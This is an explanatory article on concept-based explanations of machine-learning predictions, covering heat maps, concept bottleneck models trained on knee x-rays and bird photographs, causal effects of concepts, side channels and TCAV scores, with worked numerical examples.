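# Concept-based explanations and auxiliary causal variables for interpreting model predictions

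## What does it mean to explain a prediction by concepts?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms that people already use to describe the input. A concept is a property of the input that people can name and label, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space" in a knee x-ray, or "black wing" or "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird. An image classifier, however, receives a grid of pixel values and a language model receives tokens (words or pieces of words), neither of which a radiologist would use to explain a diagnosis. Some researchers therefore build the concepts into the model, so that every prediction has to pass through them. Others take a finished model and look for concepts in its internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A third group studies how the model's predictions vary with concepts that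 people have labelled separately, without examining the model's internals.

### What a heat map leaves out

The more common kind of explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map. A program scores each pixel or word by its contribution to the output and colours the input to match. Some programs compute how fast the output changes as a pixel changes. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output falls.

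Heat maps can help when knowing which part of an image mattered is enough to explain the prediction. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to learn how three image classifiers behaved. Participants studied images and a classifier's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output on new images without maps. One classifier separated huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. Participants who had trained with the best of the six kinds of map scored about a third higher on this task than those who had trained with none. Maps also helped, though less, with a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families. No kind of map helped with the third task, which used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier got wrong. Colin and colleagues suspect that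 participants knew where to look but not what to look for. A bright patch on a fox's ear, for example, does not show whether the pointed tip or the broad base mattered. In support, they found that maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, though with only three datasets this pattern is no more than suggestive. Fel's doctoral work, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion, that heat maps are enough to catch simple biases but do little for users in complex cases.

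A heat map can show which part of an image influenced a prediction without showing which property of that part mattered. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heat maps for different bird species look almost identical because they mostly mark the head or upper body. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, ran two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, on a bird classifier. The tools highlighted the birds' bodies, which did not reveal whether wing shape or wing pattern had mattered. A sharper map would not separate these properties, because they occupy the same pixels. Even experts can disagree about what a heat map highlights. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*,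 showed 36 radiologists the heat maps of a lung-cancer detector, and the radiologists agreed on what was highlighted, such as a vessel or a nodule, in only 5 of 41 areas. A model can also depend on the correct region for the wrong reason, a possibility that *Mask of Truth* raises for networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye.

A concept vocabulary gives people words for what a model responded to. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) discuss a standard image classifier that labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The heat map did not explain the mistake. Their method sorts the network's activations on many image crops into recurring patterns. The two patterns that most influenced this prediction were what they describe as "dirt", common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow from a drive. A person can understand that explanation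 and dispute it. However, people name the patterns by looking at sample crops, and they can choose the wrong name.

Researchers also dispute whether heat maps reflect the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor the data. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of these conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks used in the tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a broad class of methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their theorem concerns how these methods divide credit among inputs and does not require the inputs to be pixels, so treating concepts as the inputs does not by itself solve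 the problem.

### The knee x-ray and its symbols

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the notation that much of the field now uses. One of its two applications is grading arthritis in knee x-rays.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the knee example |
|---|---|---|
| x | the input | the pixels of the x-ray |
| c | the true concept values | ten properties that radiologists graded, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing |
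| y | the true label | a four-level grade of severity |
| g | the concept encoder | the part of the model that turns x into concept scores |
| f | the label predictor | the part that turns concept scores into a predicted grade |

In a concept bottleneck model, g computes concept scores ĉ = g(x) from the input x, and f computes the prediction ŷ = f(ĉ) from those scores alone. The hats mark the model's estimates, as opposed to the true values. A radiologist who sees that an apparent bone spur is only a flaw in the image can intervene on the model by setting the spur score to "none" and having f recompute the grade. If the predicted grade drops, the spur score was contributing to it. An ordinary network has no such scores to edit, so researchers must first find something in it that corresponds to a bone spur.

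### Confounders, interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose a model gives high grades to most knees with calcification. The calcification may have raised the grades, or bone spurs may have raised them and calcification may just occur in the same knees. Sani and colleagues approach such cases through the philosopher James Woodward's theory that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer one, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height. Correlation cannot express this difference because it is the same in both directions.

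A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. The clinic where a knee x-ray is taken is a likely confounder. Clinics differ in their equipment, which affects how an image looks, and Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes also differ between clinics. A small neural network can identify the clinic from the x-ray with over 95% accuracy, so a model could use the clinic to predict the outcome without relying on anything about the knee. The same group then trained models that "predicted" from knee x-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, such models rely on differences in equipment and on site markers, and when the researchers removed one of these cues, the models used another.

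An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts its dependence on whatever normally determines it. The usual notation is do(C = 1), for "make concept C present". Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a bicycle detector trained on street scenes in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. Scenes with cars will get high bicycle scores on average. If someone edits the cars out and the scores stay put, the cars were never a cause. The average causal effect of a concept on the prediction is the difference between two such interventions:

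E[ŷ | do(C = 1)] − E[ŷ | do(C = 0)]

where E stands for the average over inputs. Goyal and colleagues also built a case where they could compute it exactly. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Recolouring a bar left the trained network's answer unchanged, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a widely used score based on a network's internal activations, nevertheless rated colour at 1.0, its maximum. They think the correlation between colour and class probably misled it.

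A counterfactual describes how one particular case would be if one concept were changed and everything not caused by that concept stayed the same. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) approximates such cases using 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable, which crowdworkers were asked to rewrite as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. For example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter could be rewritten to have a friendly waiter and the same lobster and decor. In explainable AI, "counterfactual explanation" is often used more loosely to mean a similar input with a different prediction. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "contrastive" for these explanations instead.

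### A worked example

Take an invented model that scores restaurant reviews as

ŷ = 0.5 × food + 0.3 × service

where each concept is 1 if good and 0 if bad. Good and bad are equally common for both, and food and service agree in 80% of reviews, perhaps because well-run restaurants tend to get both right. Good management is then the confounder.

| Food | Service | Share of reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
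| good | good | 40% | 0.8 |
| good | bad | 10% | 0.5 |
| bad | good | 10% | 0.3 |
| bad | bad | 40% | 0.0 |

An analyst who does not know the formula might compare reviews that report good service with reviews that report bad service. Four in five reviews with good service also report good food, so the average score for good service is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. Only one in five reviews with bad service reports good food, so the average score for bad service is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. The analyst would therefore estimate the effect of service as 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

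If the analyst changes the service in a single review and leaves the food as it was, the score moves by 0.3, whichever review the analyst picks. The comparison gave twice that effect because it also included the effect of food. Good food raises the score by 0.5 and is 60 percentage points more common among the reviews with good service, which adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. More reviews would not shrink this error. Even if the model gave service no weight, the comparison would still show an effect of 0.3.

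The figure of 0.3 depends on the assumption that service has no effect on the food rating. If a friendly waiter makes diners think better of the lobster, the counterfactual review must include that improvement, and the effect of service on the score is more than 0.3.

### Causes of the output and causes in the world

All of this concerns the model's score. Whether better service makes diners happier is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse because both sound like "does service matter?". Abraham and colleagues measured an effect for each by comparing original reviews with rewritten versions. They recorded how a classifier's output changed and how human readers' star ratings changed.

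Koh and colleagues say explicitly that they study only the model's side: what happens to ŷ when someone changes ĉ, and not what happens to y when someone changes c in reality. Their example is swelling. A swollen knee is good evidence of arthritis, so a model may use it, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis. Bjøru and colleagues make the general point that the input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the true attribute. Disease alters the bone and the bone alters the image, while the pixels do nothing to the disease. (The severity grade is a borderline case, since radiologists assign it from what they see on the x-ray.)

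Even for someone who cares only about the output, intervening on the model differs from intervening on the world. Setting the bone-spur score by hand intervenes on the model and shows how f uses that score. Removing the actual spur and taking a new x-ray intervenes on the world, and it changes the prediction in the same way only if g's new bone-spur score reflects the removal and its other scores stay the same.

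### Auxiliary variables

Real spurs are hard to remove for an experiment, so much of the work on causal explanation relies on extra data instead. An auxiliary variable is one that researchers label or measure to explain the predictor or identify its concepts, and that is not an input to the predictor. The term covers three rather different uses.

Sani and colleagues used auxiliary variables as candidate causes of the prediction. Their bird classifier received only pixels, but the photographs came with 312 annotated attributes, such as eye colour and wing shape. They searched these for attributes that cause the predicted class rather than merely share a hidden cause with it.

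In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) use the class label as an instrument, a variable that is correlated with the concepts but independent of the confounder. Such a variable can help remove the confounder's influence.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes a way to recover concepts that nobody has named beforehand. It treats the data as a scrambled mixture of hidden components and uses side information, such as the time of each measurement, to make the components identifiable. This means that only one set of components fits the data and the assumptions, apart from their order and the scale of each one. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the original proofs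 don't show how much data is enough. Someone still has to look at each recovered component and decide which concept it represents, such as "bone spur".

### Three tests of an explanation

An explanation such as "the model predicted severe arthritis mainly because of a bone spur" can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test.

Concept faithfulness is the degree to which a score tracks its concept. Koh and colleagues note that editing a score is meaningful only if the score matches the true concept, and they estimate this from its accuracy on x-rays kept out of training. They add that a skewed test set can make a model that has learned a spurious correlation look better than it is, for example when the same clinics supplied both the training and test images. Good average accuracy can also hide concepts that are predicted poorly. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tests whether concept scores respond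 to changes in the relevant image regions. Its results depended strongly on the concept, and it recommends auditing each one separately. Even an accurate score may carry information about the label beyond the concept itself, a problem known as leakage.

Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that a classifier can detect a concept in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that concept to make its prediction. Similarly, language models that explain their answers in words can cite concepts that did not affect those answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests for this in clinical models by ablation, which means removing a cited medical concept and checking whether the answer changes. Only 19.2% of 156 symptom concepts had affected the answer. Anatomical concepts had the highest share of the reported categories, at 31.8% of 170. In one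 case the model cited both maternal substance use and cardiac anomalies, but only the cardiac anomalies affected the answer.

An explanation is causally faithful if the effect it gives a concept equals that concept's real effect on the prediction. This requires both that the prediction depends on the concept and that the stated effect is the right size. An analyst who credits service with 0.6 in the restaurant model has chosen a concept that is present and that the model uses, but is still wrong by a factor of two. Abraham and colleagues tested this on real reviews by comparing the effects that leading explanation methods gave with the actual change in a classifier's output between original and rewritten texts. Most of the methods did not beat a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired mix of aspects and takes the difference in output between the two reviews as the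 effect.

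## How does a concept bottleneck model work?

Researchers were predicting labels from concept scores alone before the term "concept bottleneck model" existed. In 2009 Kumar and colleagues used hand-chosen attributes in this way to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. Neural networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these classifiers, which gave the impression that using concepts reduces accuracy.

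Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020. They resize one layer of an ordinary neural network so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty for any difference between a unit's output and the label a person gave for its concept. People have to label concepts only for the training data, because the model predicts the concept scores for a new x-ray.

### Three ways to train it

Each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and its true label y. The loss L_C measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, summed over all concepts, and the loss L_Y measures how far the prediction is from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

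| Scheme | What g minimises | What f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time as g |

The sums run over the training examples. In independent training, f learns from the concept values people recorded, although it will receive g's estimates when the model is used. In sequential training, f learns from g's estimates and can adjust to g's mistakes. For example, if g often misses small spurs, f can give more weight to narrowing. Joint training also lets the scores move away from the concept labels where that improves the final prediction.

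The weight λ controls how strongly joint training penalizes concept predictions that differ from the concept labels. As λ approaches zero, the labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best predictions while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task.

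### A correction, step by step

Take an invented label predictor for the knee:

severity = 0.5 + 1.2 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing

For one x-ray, g outputs 0.9 for spur and 0.2 for narrowing, so the predicted severity is 0.5 + 1.08 + 0.20 = 1.78. If a radiologist corrects the mistaken spur score to 0, the prediction drops to 0.5 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.70. The narrowing score stays at 0.2, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

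Whether the correction helps depends on the true severity. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's "intervenability" as the average fall in its prediction loss when someone edits its concepts. If the true severity here is 1, the squared error falls from 0.61 to 0.09, so this x-ray contributes 0.52 to the average. A negative average would mean that the edits make predictions worse overall.

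A network can also predict concepts without using them to predict severity. In a multi-task model, the same internal activations feed two outputs, one for the concepts and one for the severity. Learning to predict spurs may improve those activations, but the model doesn't compute severity from the spur score, so if the radiologist sets that score to 0, the predicted severity stays at 1.78. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell this model from a bottleneck, since both would give the same concept scores and severity.

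### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients. The label is the standard radiological grade of arthritis, with the two lowest levels merged to give a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are grades of bone spurs, hardened bone and joint space narrowing at different places in the knee. Radiologists had graded spurs and hardening only in people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study. Koh and colleagues set both to zero for everyone else, so those zeros partly reflect the absence of a diagnosis.

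The bird data consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge marked attributes in each photograph, and their answers were noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, for example, they labelled every crow as having black wings. They kept the 112 concepts that at least ten species shared. The labels describe the typical member of a species and can be wrong for a young bird, or for a female whose colouring differs from the male's.

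The table gives errors on images not used in training, measured as root mean square error for knees and as the share of wrong answers for birds. A standard network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from linear probes, which are simple models trained afterwards to predict each concept from the network's activations.

| Model | Severity error (knees) | Species error (birds) | Concept error (knees) | Concept error (birds) |
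|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. It did reduce accuracy on birds, where the joint model misnamed 19.9% and the other two bottleneck models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. The multi-task model did best, at 16.2%, which suggests that the concept labels were useful and that the loss of accuracy came from making every prediction depend only on them. The concept error rate was low, at 3.1%, but with 112 concepts that still means three or four wrong scores per photograph.

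Koh and colleagues also sketch when a bottleneck should help, using a simplified case in which all relationships are linear. With k concepts, an input of d numbers and ever more training data, they compare the excess error (the part that better training could remove) of an independent bottleneck with that of a standard model. The ratio is at most

((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² is the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the two noise levels are swapped, the bound is 0.91 and the advantage may nearly vanish. A few clean concepts help most when the label is noisy.

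### What corrections achieved

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with the recorded concept labels. On the knee data, correcting two concepts cut the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and the best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values.

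Corrections can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the knee data, the joint model's scores matched the concepts less well, and inserting the true values slightly raised the error. Corrections also helped less when f was a linear formula than when it was a small neural network, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain. The two versions had been about equally accurate before the corrections.

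Correcting the bird models is more awkward because f works with logits, unbounded numbers that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities between 0 and 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that tying each concept's probability to a single number helps make editing feasible, since a user has to know which internal value stands for "present". But no finite logit means "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A version that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections but had a higher error before any corrections, 0.224 instead of 0.199.

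A simulated expert corrected related bird concepts together, such as all the wing colours, taking the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the expert had corrected several groups. The paper acknowledges that these results are optimistic, because the expert never errs and always supplies the typical attributes of the correct species.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck protects against misleading backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and placed each species against its own kind of scene, so that all robins might appear against the sky, and then reshuffled the scenes in the test images. The standard network misnamed 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misnamed 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so in training it appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it.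 A concept found in only one species would lack this protection, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### What the construction guarantees

Because ŷ = f(g(x)), the prediction depends on the input only through the scores. Two x-rays with identical scores get identical predictions, however different the images look. Anyone with access to f can also compute exactly how changing a score changes the prediction.

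The architecture alone does not guarantee that a score measures its named concept. The standard network in Koh and colleagues' comparison also had a layer with one unit per concept and made its predictions from that layer alone, as ŷ = f(g(x)). But its units were not tied to particular concepts, because it was trained without the concept labels. Only the concept loss ties a unit to a concept such as "bone spur", and it does not rule out leakage.

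The design also assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this as y ⊥ x | c in their survey *What's in the Bottle?*, meaning that once the concepts are known, the input gives no further information about the label. Whether this holds depends on the knees or birds being classified, and no choice of architecture can make it true. When it fails, either the model loses accuracy or its concept scores also encode the missing information.

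Some recent models can bypass the bottleneck entirely because of what *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* describes as a "linearity problem". Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. If g computes the concept scores as weighted sums of a backbone's features, f is also linear, and there are at least as many concepts as features, then almost any linear classifier on the features can be rewritten to pass through the scores, so the concepts don't restrict which classifier the model can learn. The proposed remedy is a non-linear layer after the concept scores.

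### Vectors instead of single scores

Knab and colleagues surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, including 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images. Most still use a linear label predictor, and no training scheme has become standard. Much of the work on architecture tries to recover the accuracy a model loses when its concept set is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace each score with a vector, a list of numbers. From the image, the model computes one vector for the concept being present, c⁺, and one for its being absent, c⁻. It also computes a probability p that the concept is present and passes f the mixture

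p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

If p is 0.1 for a spur that is present, a radiologist can set p to 1, and f then receives only c⁺ instead of a mixture that was nine-tenths c⁻. During training, the program randomly corrects each concept's p with a probability of one in four, so that f learns to respond to these corrections.

The vectors help most when concepts are missing. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) compared several designs on the bird data. With all 112 concepts, concept embeddings identified 79.0% of the birds correctly, and the better of two jointly trained bottlenecks identified 78.2%. With only a quarter of the concept groups, these figures fell to 75.5% and 68.4%, and a sequential bottleneck reached 40.0%.

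Using vectors weakens the guarantee, because two photographs with the same concept probabilities can now get different predictions if their vectors differ. The 2022 experiments suggest that the vectors carry more than the concept. Among the vectors for "has white wings", those of birds of the same species lay close together. The model also withstood a few wrong corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to task information in the vector for the wrong value. This information makes an expert's mistakes less harmful, but it also means that the concept's name doesn't fully describe what f receives.

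### Corrections that spread to other concepts

In a standard concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept's score doesn't change the others. If a user marks a warbler as mostly yellow, the score for "yellow crown" stays the same, although most people would revise it. Havasi and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by predicting concepts one at a time, using the earlier predictions for each new one, but this is slow when there are many concepts. In 2023, Kim and colleagues proposed a probabilistic bottleneck that gives each concept a distribution instead of a single value. This expresses uncertainty, but the model treats concepts separately, so correcting one still doesn't change the others.

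Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, model all the logits with one multivariate normal distribution, which includes a covariance Σ_ij for every pair of concepts. When a user corrects concept i, the expected logit of concept j shifts by

(Σ_ij / Σ_ii) × (new logit of i − old logit of i)

Suppose the ratio for "mostly yellow" and "yellow crown" is 0.8 and both logits start at −1, a probability of 27%. If the correction raises the "mostly yellow" logit by 3, to 2, the "yellow crown" logit rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to 1.4, a probability of 80%.

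This update starts from a logit that an optimisation procedure picks to represent the correction, so it is only approximate. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) avoids the approximation by assuming that every image belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts. A correction changes only the class probabilities, by Bayes' rule. For example, there might be two equally likely classes of bird. In the first, 90% have a black crown and 80% a black throat, and in the second, 10% and 20% do. The probability of a black throat is 50% at first. Once a user confirms a black crown, the probability of the first class rises to 90%, and that of a black throat to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. In Park's experiments, this model named 72.4% of the birds correctly before any correction, compared with 69.9% for the better stochastic bottleneck and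 67.5% for a standard one. It also gained the most from corrections on all four datasets.

Both updates treat a correction as evidence about the picture, not as a change to the bird. That is appropriate when the user is fixing a mistake, but wrong for the counterfactual question of what the model would predict if only the crown were changed to black, because the throat then has to stay as it was. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) explicitly warn that "concept interventions" differ from interventions in causal models, and liken them to asking an expert for the true value of an input feature.

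### Side channels

Another response to missing concepts is to let some information bypass them. A side channel adds unnamed units, computed from the input, to what f receives. Koh and colleagues had already named the drawback, which is that the side channel may also respond to a named concept. Suppose the knee formula becomes

severity = 0.5 + 0.6 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing + 0.6 × h

where h is an unnamed unit that also happens to detect spurs. With h at 0.9 the prediction is 1.78, as before, but setting the spur score to 0 now lowers it only to 1.24. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested models with extra units of this kind on photographs of birds and faces, they found that corrections had little effect.

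Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They run the model once as usual and once in "bottleneck mode", in which the side channel no longer depends on the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. (By their inequality, 1,000 test inputs estimate the score to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, not the 2 points they state.) They found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and that penalising disagreement between the two modes during training substantially reduced this reliance.

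A model may need its side channel even when no concept is missing. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but no weighted sum of them expresses that rule, so a linear f has to rely on the side channel. Debot and Marra conclude that a simple, readable f can make a model more dependent on information that people can't interpret.

### Choosing which concept to correct

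An expert would take longer to check all 112 concepts for a photograph than to name the bird, so the order in which the concepts are shown matters a lot. One policy selects the concept whose probability is closest to 50%. Another, CooP, bases the choice also on how much the expert's answer is likely to change the prediction. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a policy that halved the prediction error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 in random order. These figures come from simulated experts, and Knab and colleagues note that systematic tests with real users are scarce.

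Training can also prepare a model for corrections. In *Learning to Receive Help*, the model learns a policy for choosing which concepts to correct alongside its other parts, and the training loss penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more corrections came before it. On the bird and face data, correcting about a quarter of the concepts at random raised accuracy by roughly 10%. After many corrections, this model did better with randomly chosen concepts than an ordinary concept embedding model did when an oracle that knew the right answer chose the most helpful concept at each step.

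In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) check concepts in the same order for every input. They rank concepts by how much each reveals about the label, minus its overlap with those already chosen, so "red chest" drops down the list once "red breast" is on it. They then train separate label predictors on the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on, and an expert can stop checking as soon as the prediction is right. Their main result is that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, K, if the probability of having to go one level deeper falls at least as fast as the levels grow. For levels that double in size, that probability would have to halve at each level. On the bird data they measured a decay factor of 0.96. If that is the factor per level, their theorem implies that the number of checks grows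 roughly as K^0.95, which is barely better than checking every concept.

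## How are concepts found in a model that was not built around them?

Most datasets have no concept labels, so researchers usually have to look for concepts in a trained network's activations. One way is to examine single neurons. Lee and colleagues describe "network dissection", which uses images in which people have outlined a concept, such as a bird's head. The method marks the area where a neuron is most active, then divides that area's overlap with the outlined area by the total area the two cover. A neuron with a high ratio counts as a detector for that concept.

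Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One study in Lee and colleagues' survey matched neurons to logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water or river) and not blue". Another found that a weighted combination of neurons usually represents a concept better than any single neuron. The weights define a direction in activation space, where each neuron is an axis and each image is a point.

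### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find these directions from examples. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras. The analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector for "striped" is perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side.

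The pictures of a concept need not come from the network's training data, and a few can be enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that "arms" mattered to the network's predictions of the class "dumbbell", probably because arms hold dumbbells in many photographs. The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures also indicates where in the network a concept becomes readable. Colours were easy to read at every layer, while objects and people were easier to read in later layers.

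A vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be the concept the analyst intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pictures of pinstripes ranked highest.

### The TCAV score

The next step is to find out whether the network's output responds to the direction. Let a be an image's activations, h(a) the zebra logit that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The directional derivative is

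S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit changes with each activation. Take a layer with only two neurons, a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6) and a photograph for which the gradient is (2, −1). Then S = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so a tiny step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit.

Kim and colleagues repeat this for every image of the class. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of those images with a positive S. If 90 out of 100 zebra photographs have a positive S, the score is 0.9.

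Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues retrain the vector against many different random sets, typically 500. They discard the concept if a t-test does not show that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the test removed "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

They also checked the TCAV score against networks whose behaviour they could establish independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed how much it depended on the caption. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV scores showed the same. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too.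 Fifty people who saw heat maps from these networks correctly picked whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The method has also helped explain a medical model's mistakes. A network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. The method showed that the network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade.

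### Why a derivative is not yet an effect

The TCAV score omits the size of a concept's effect because it counts only the signs of derivatives. In the earlier restaurant model, ŷ = 0.5 × food + 0.3 × service, if the two concept vectors line up exactly with food and service, both derivatives are positive for every review, so both concepts score 1.0. Service would still score 1.0 if its weight were 0.001. Kim and colleagues note that a different score could use the size of the derivative. But a derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal step, and going from bad service to good is a large step, over which a network's response can change direction.

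Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that a TCAV score can miss a concept entirely. For example, a label might be 1 when exactly one of two concepts, p and q, is present. The smooth formula p + q − 2pq gives that label, and its derivative with respect to p is 1 − 2q, which is +1 when q is absent and −1 when q is present. Adding or removing p always changes the label, but if both ways of getting a 1 are equally common, the TCAV score for p is 0.5, which the significance test treats as no relation.

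The direction may also fail to isolate its concept. Suppose the restaurant model gave service no weight, but the example reviews with good service mostly praised the food as well. If the "service" vector points even slightly towards food, the derivative is positive for every review and service scores 1.0. Something similar may explain the maximum TCAV score for an irrelevant colour in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. Koh and colleagues make the related point that even when a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change that concept alone. Moving them along the vector may change other concepts too, or produce activations that no real image would.

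### How much of the prediction the concepts cover

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh and colleagues therefore measure how well a set of concepts can stand in for the activations. They compute how strongly each part of an image points in each concept's direction, and set weak values to zero. A small added network then tries to rebuild the original activations from these scores alone, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from the rebuilt activations. The completeness of the set is

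(A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable in this way, A_model the accuracy of the unaltered network and A_random the accuracy of guessing. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing 50% and the concept version 80%, completeness is 30/40 = 0.75. Because the comparison is with the network's own accuracy, a set can score 1 and still lack information about the label that the network also misses.

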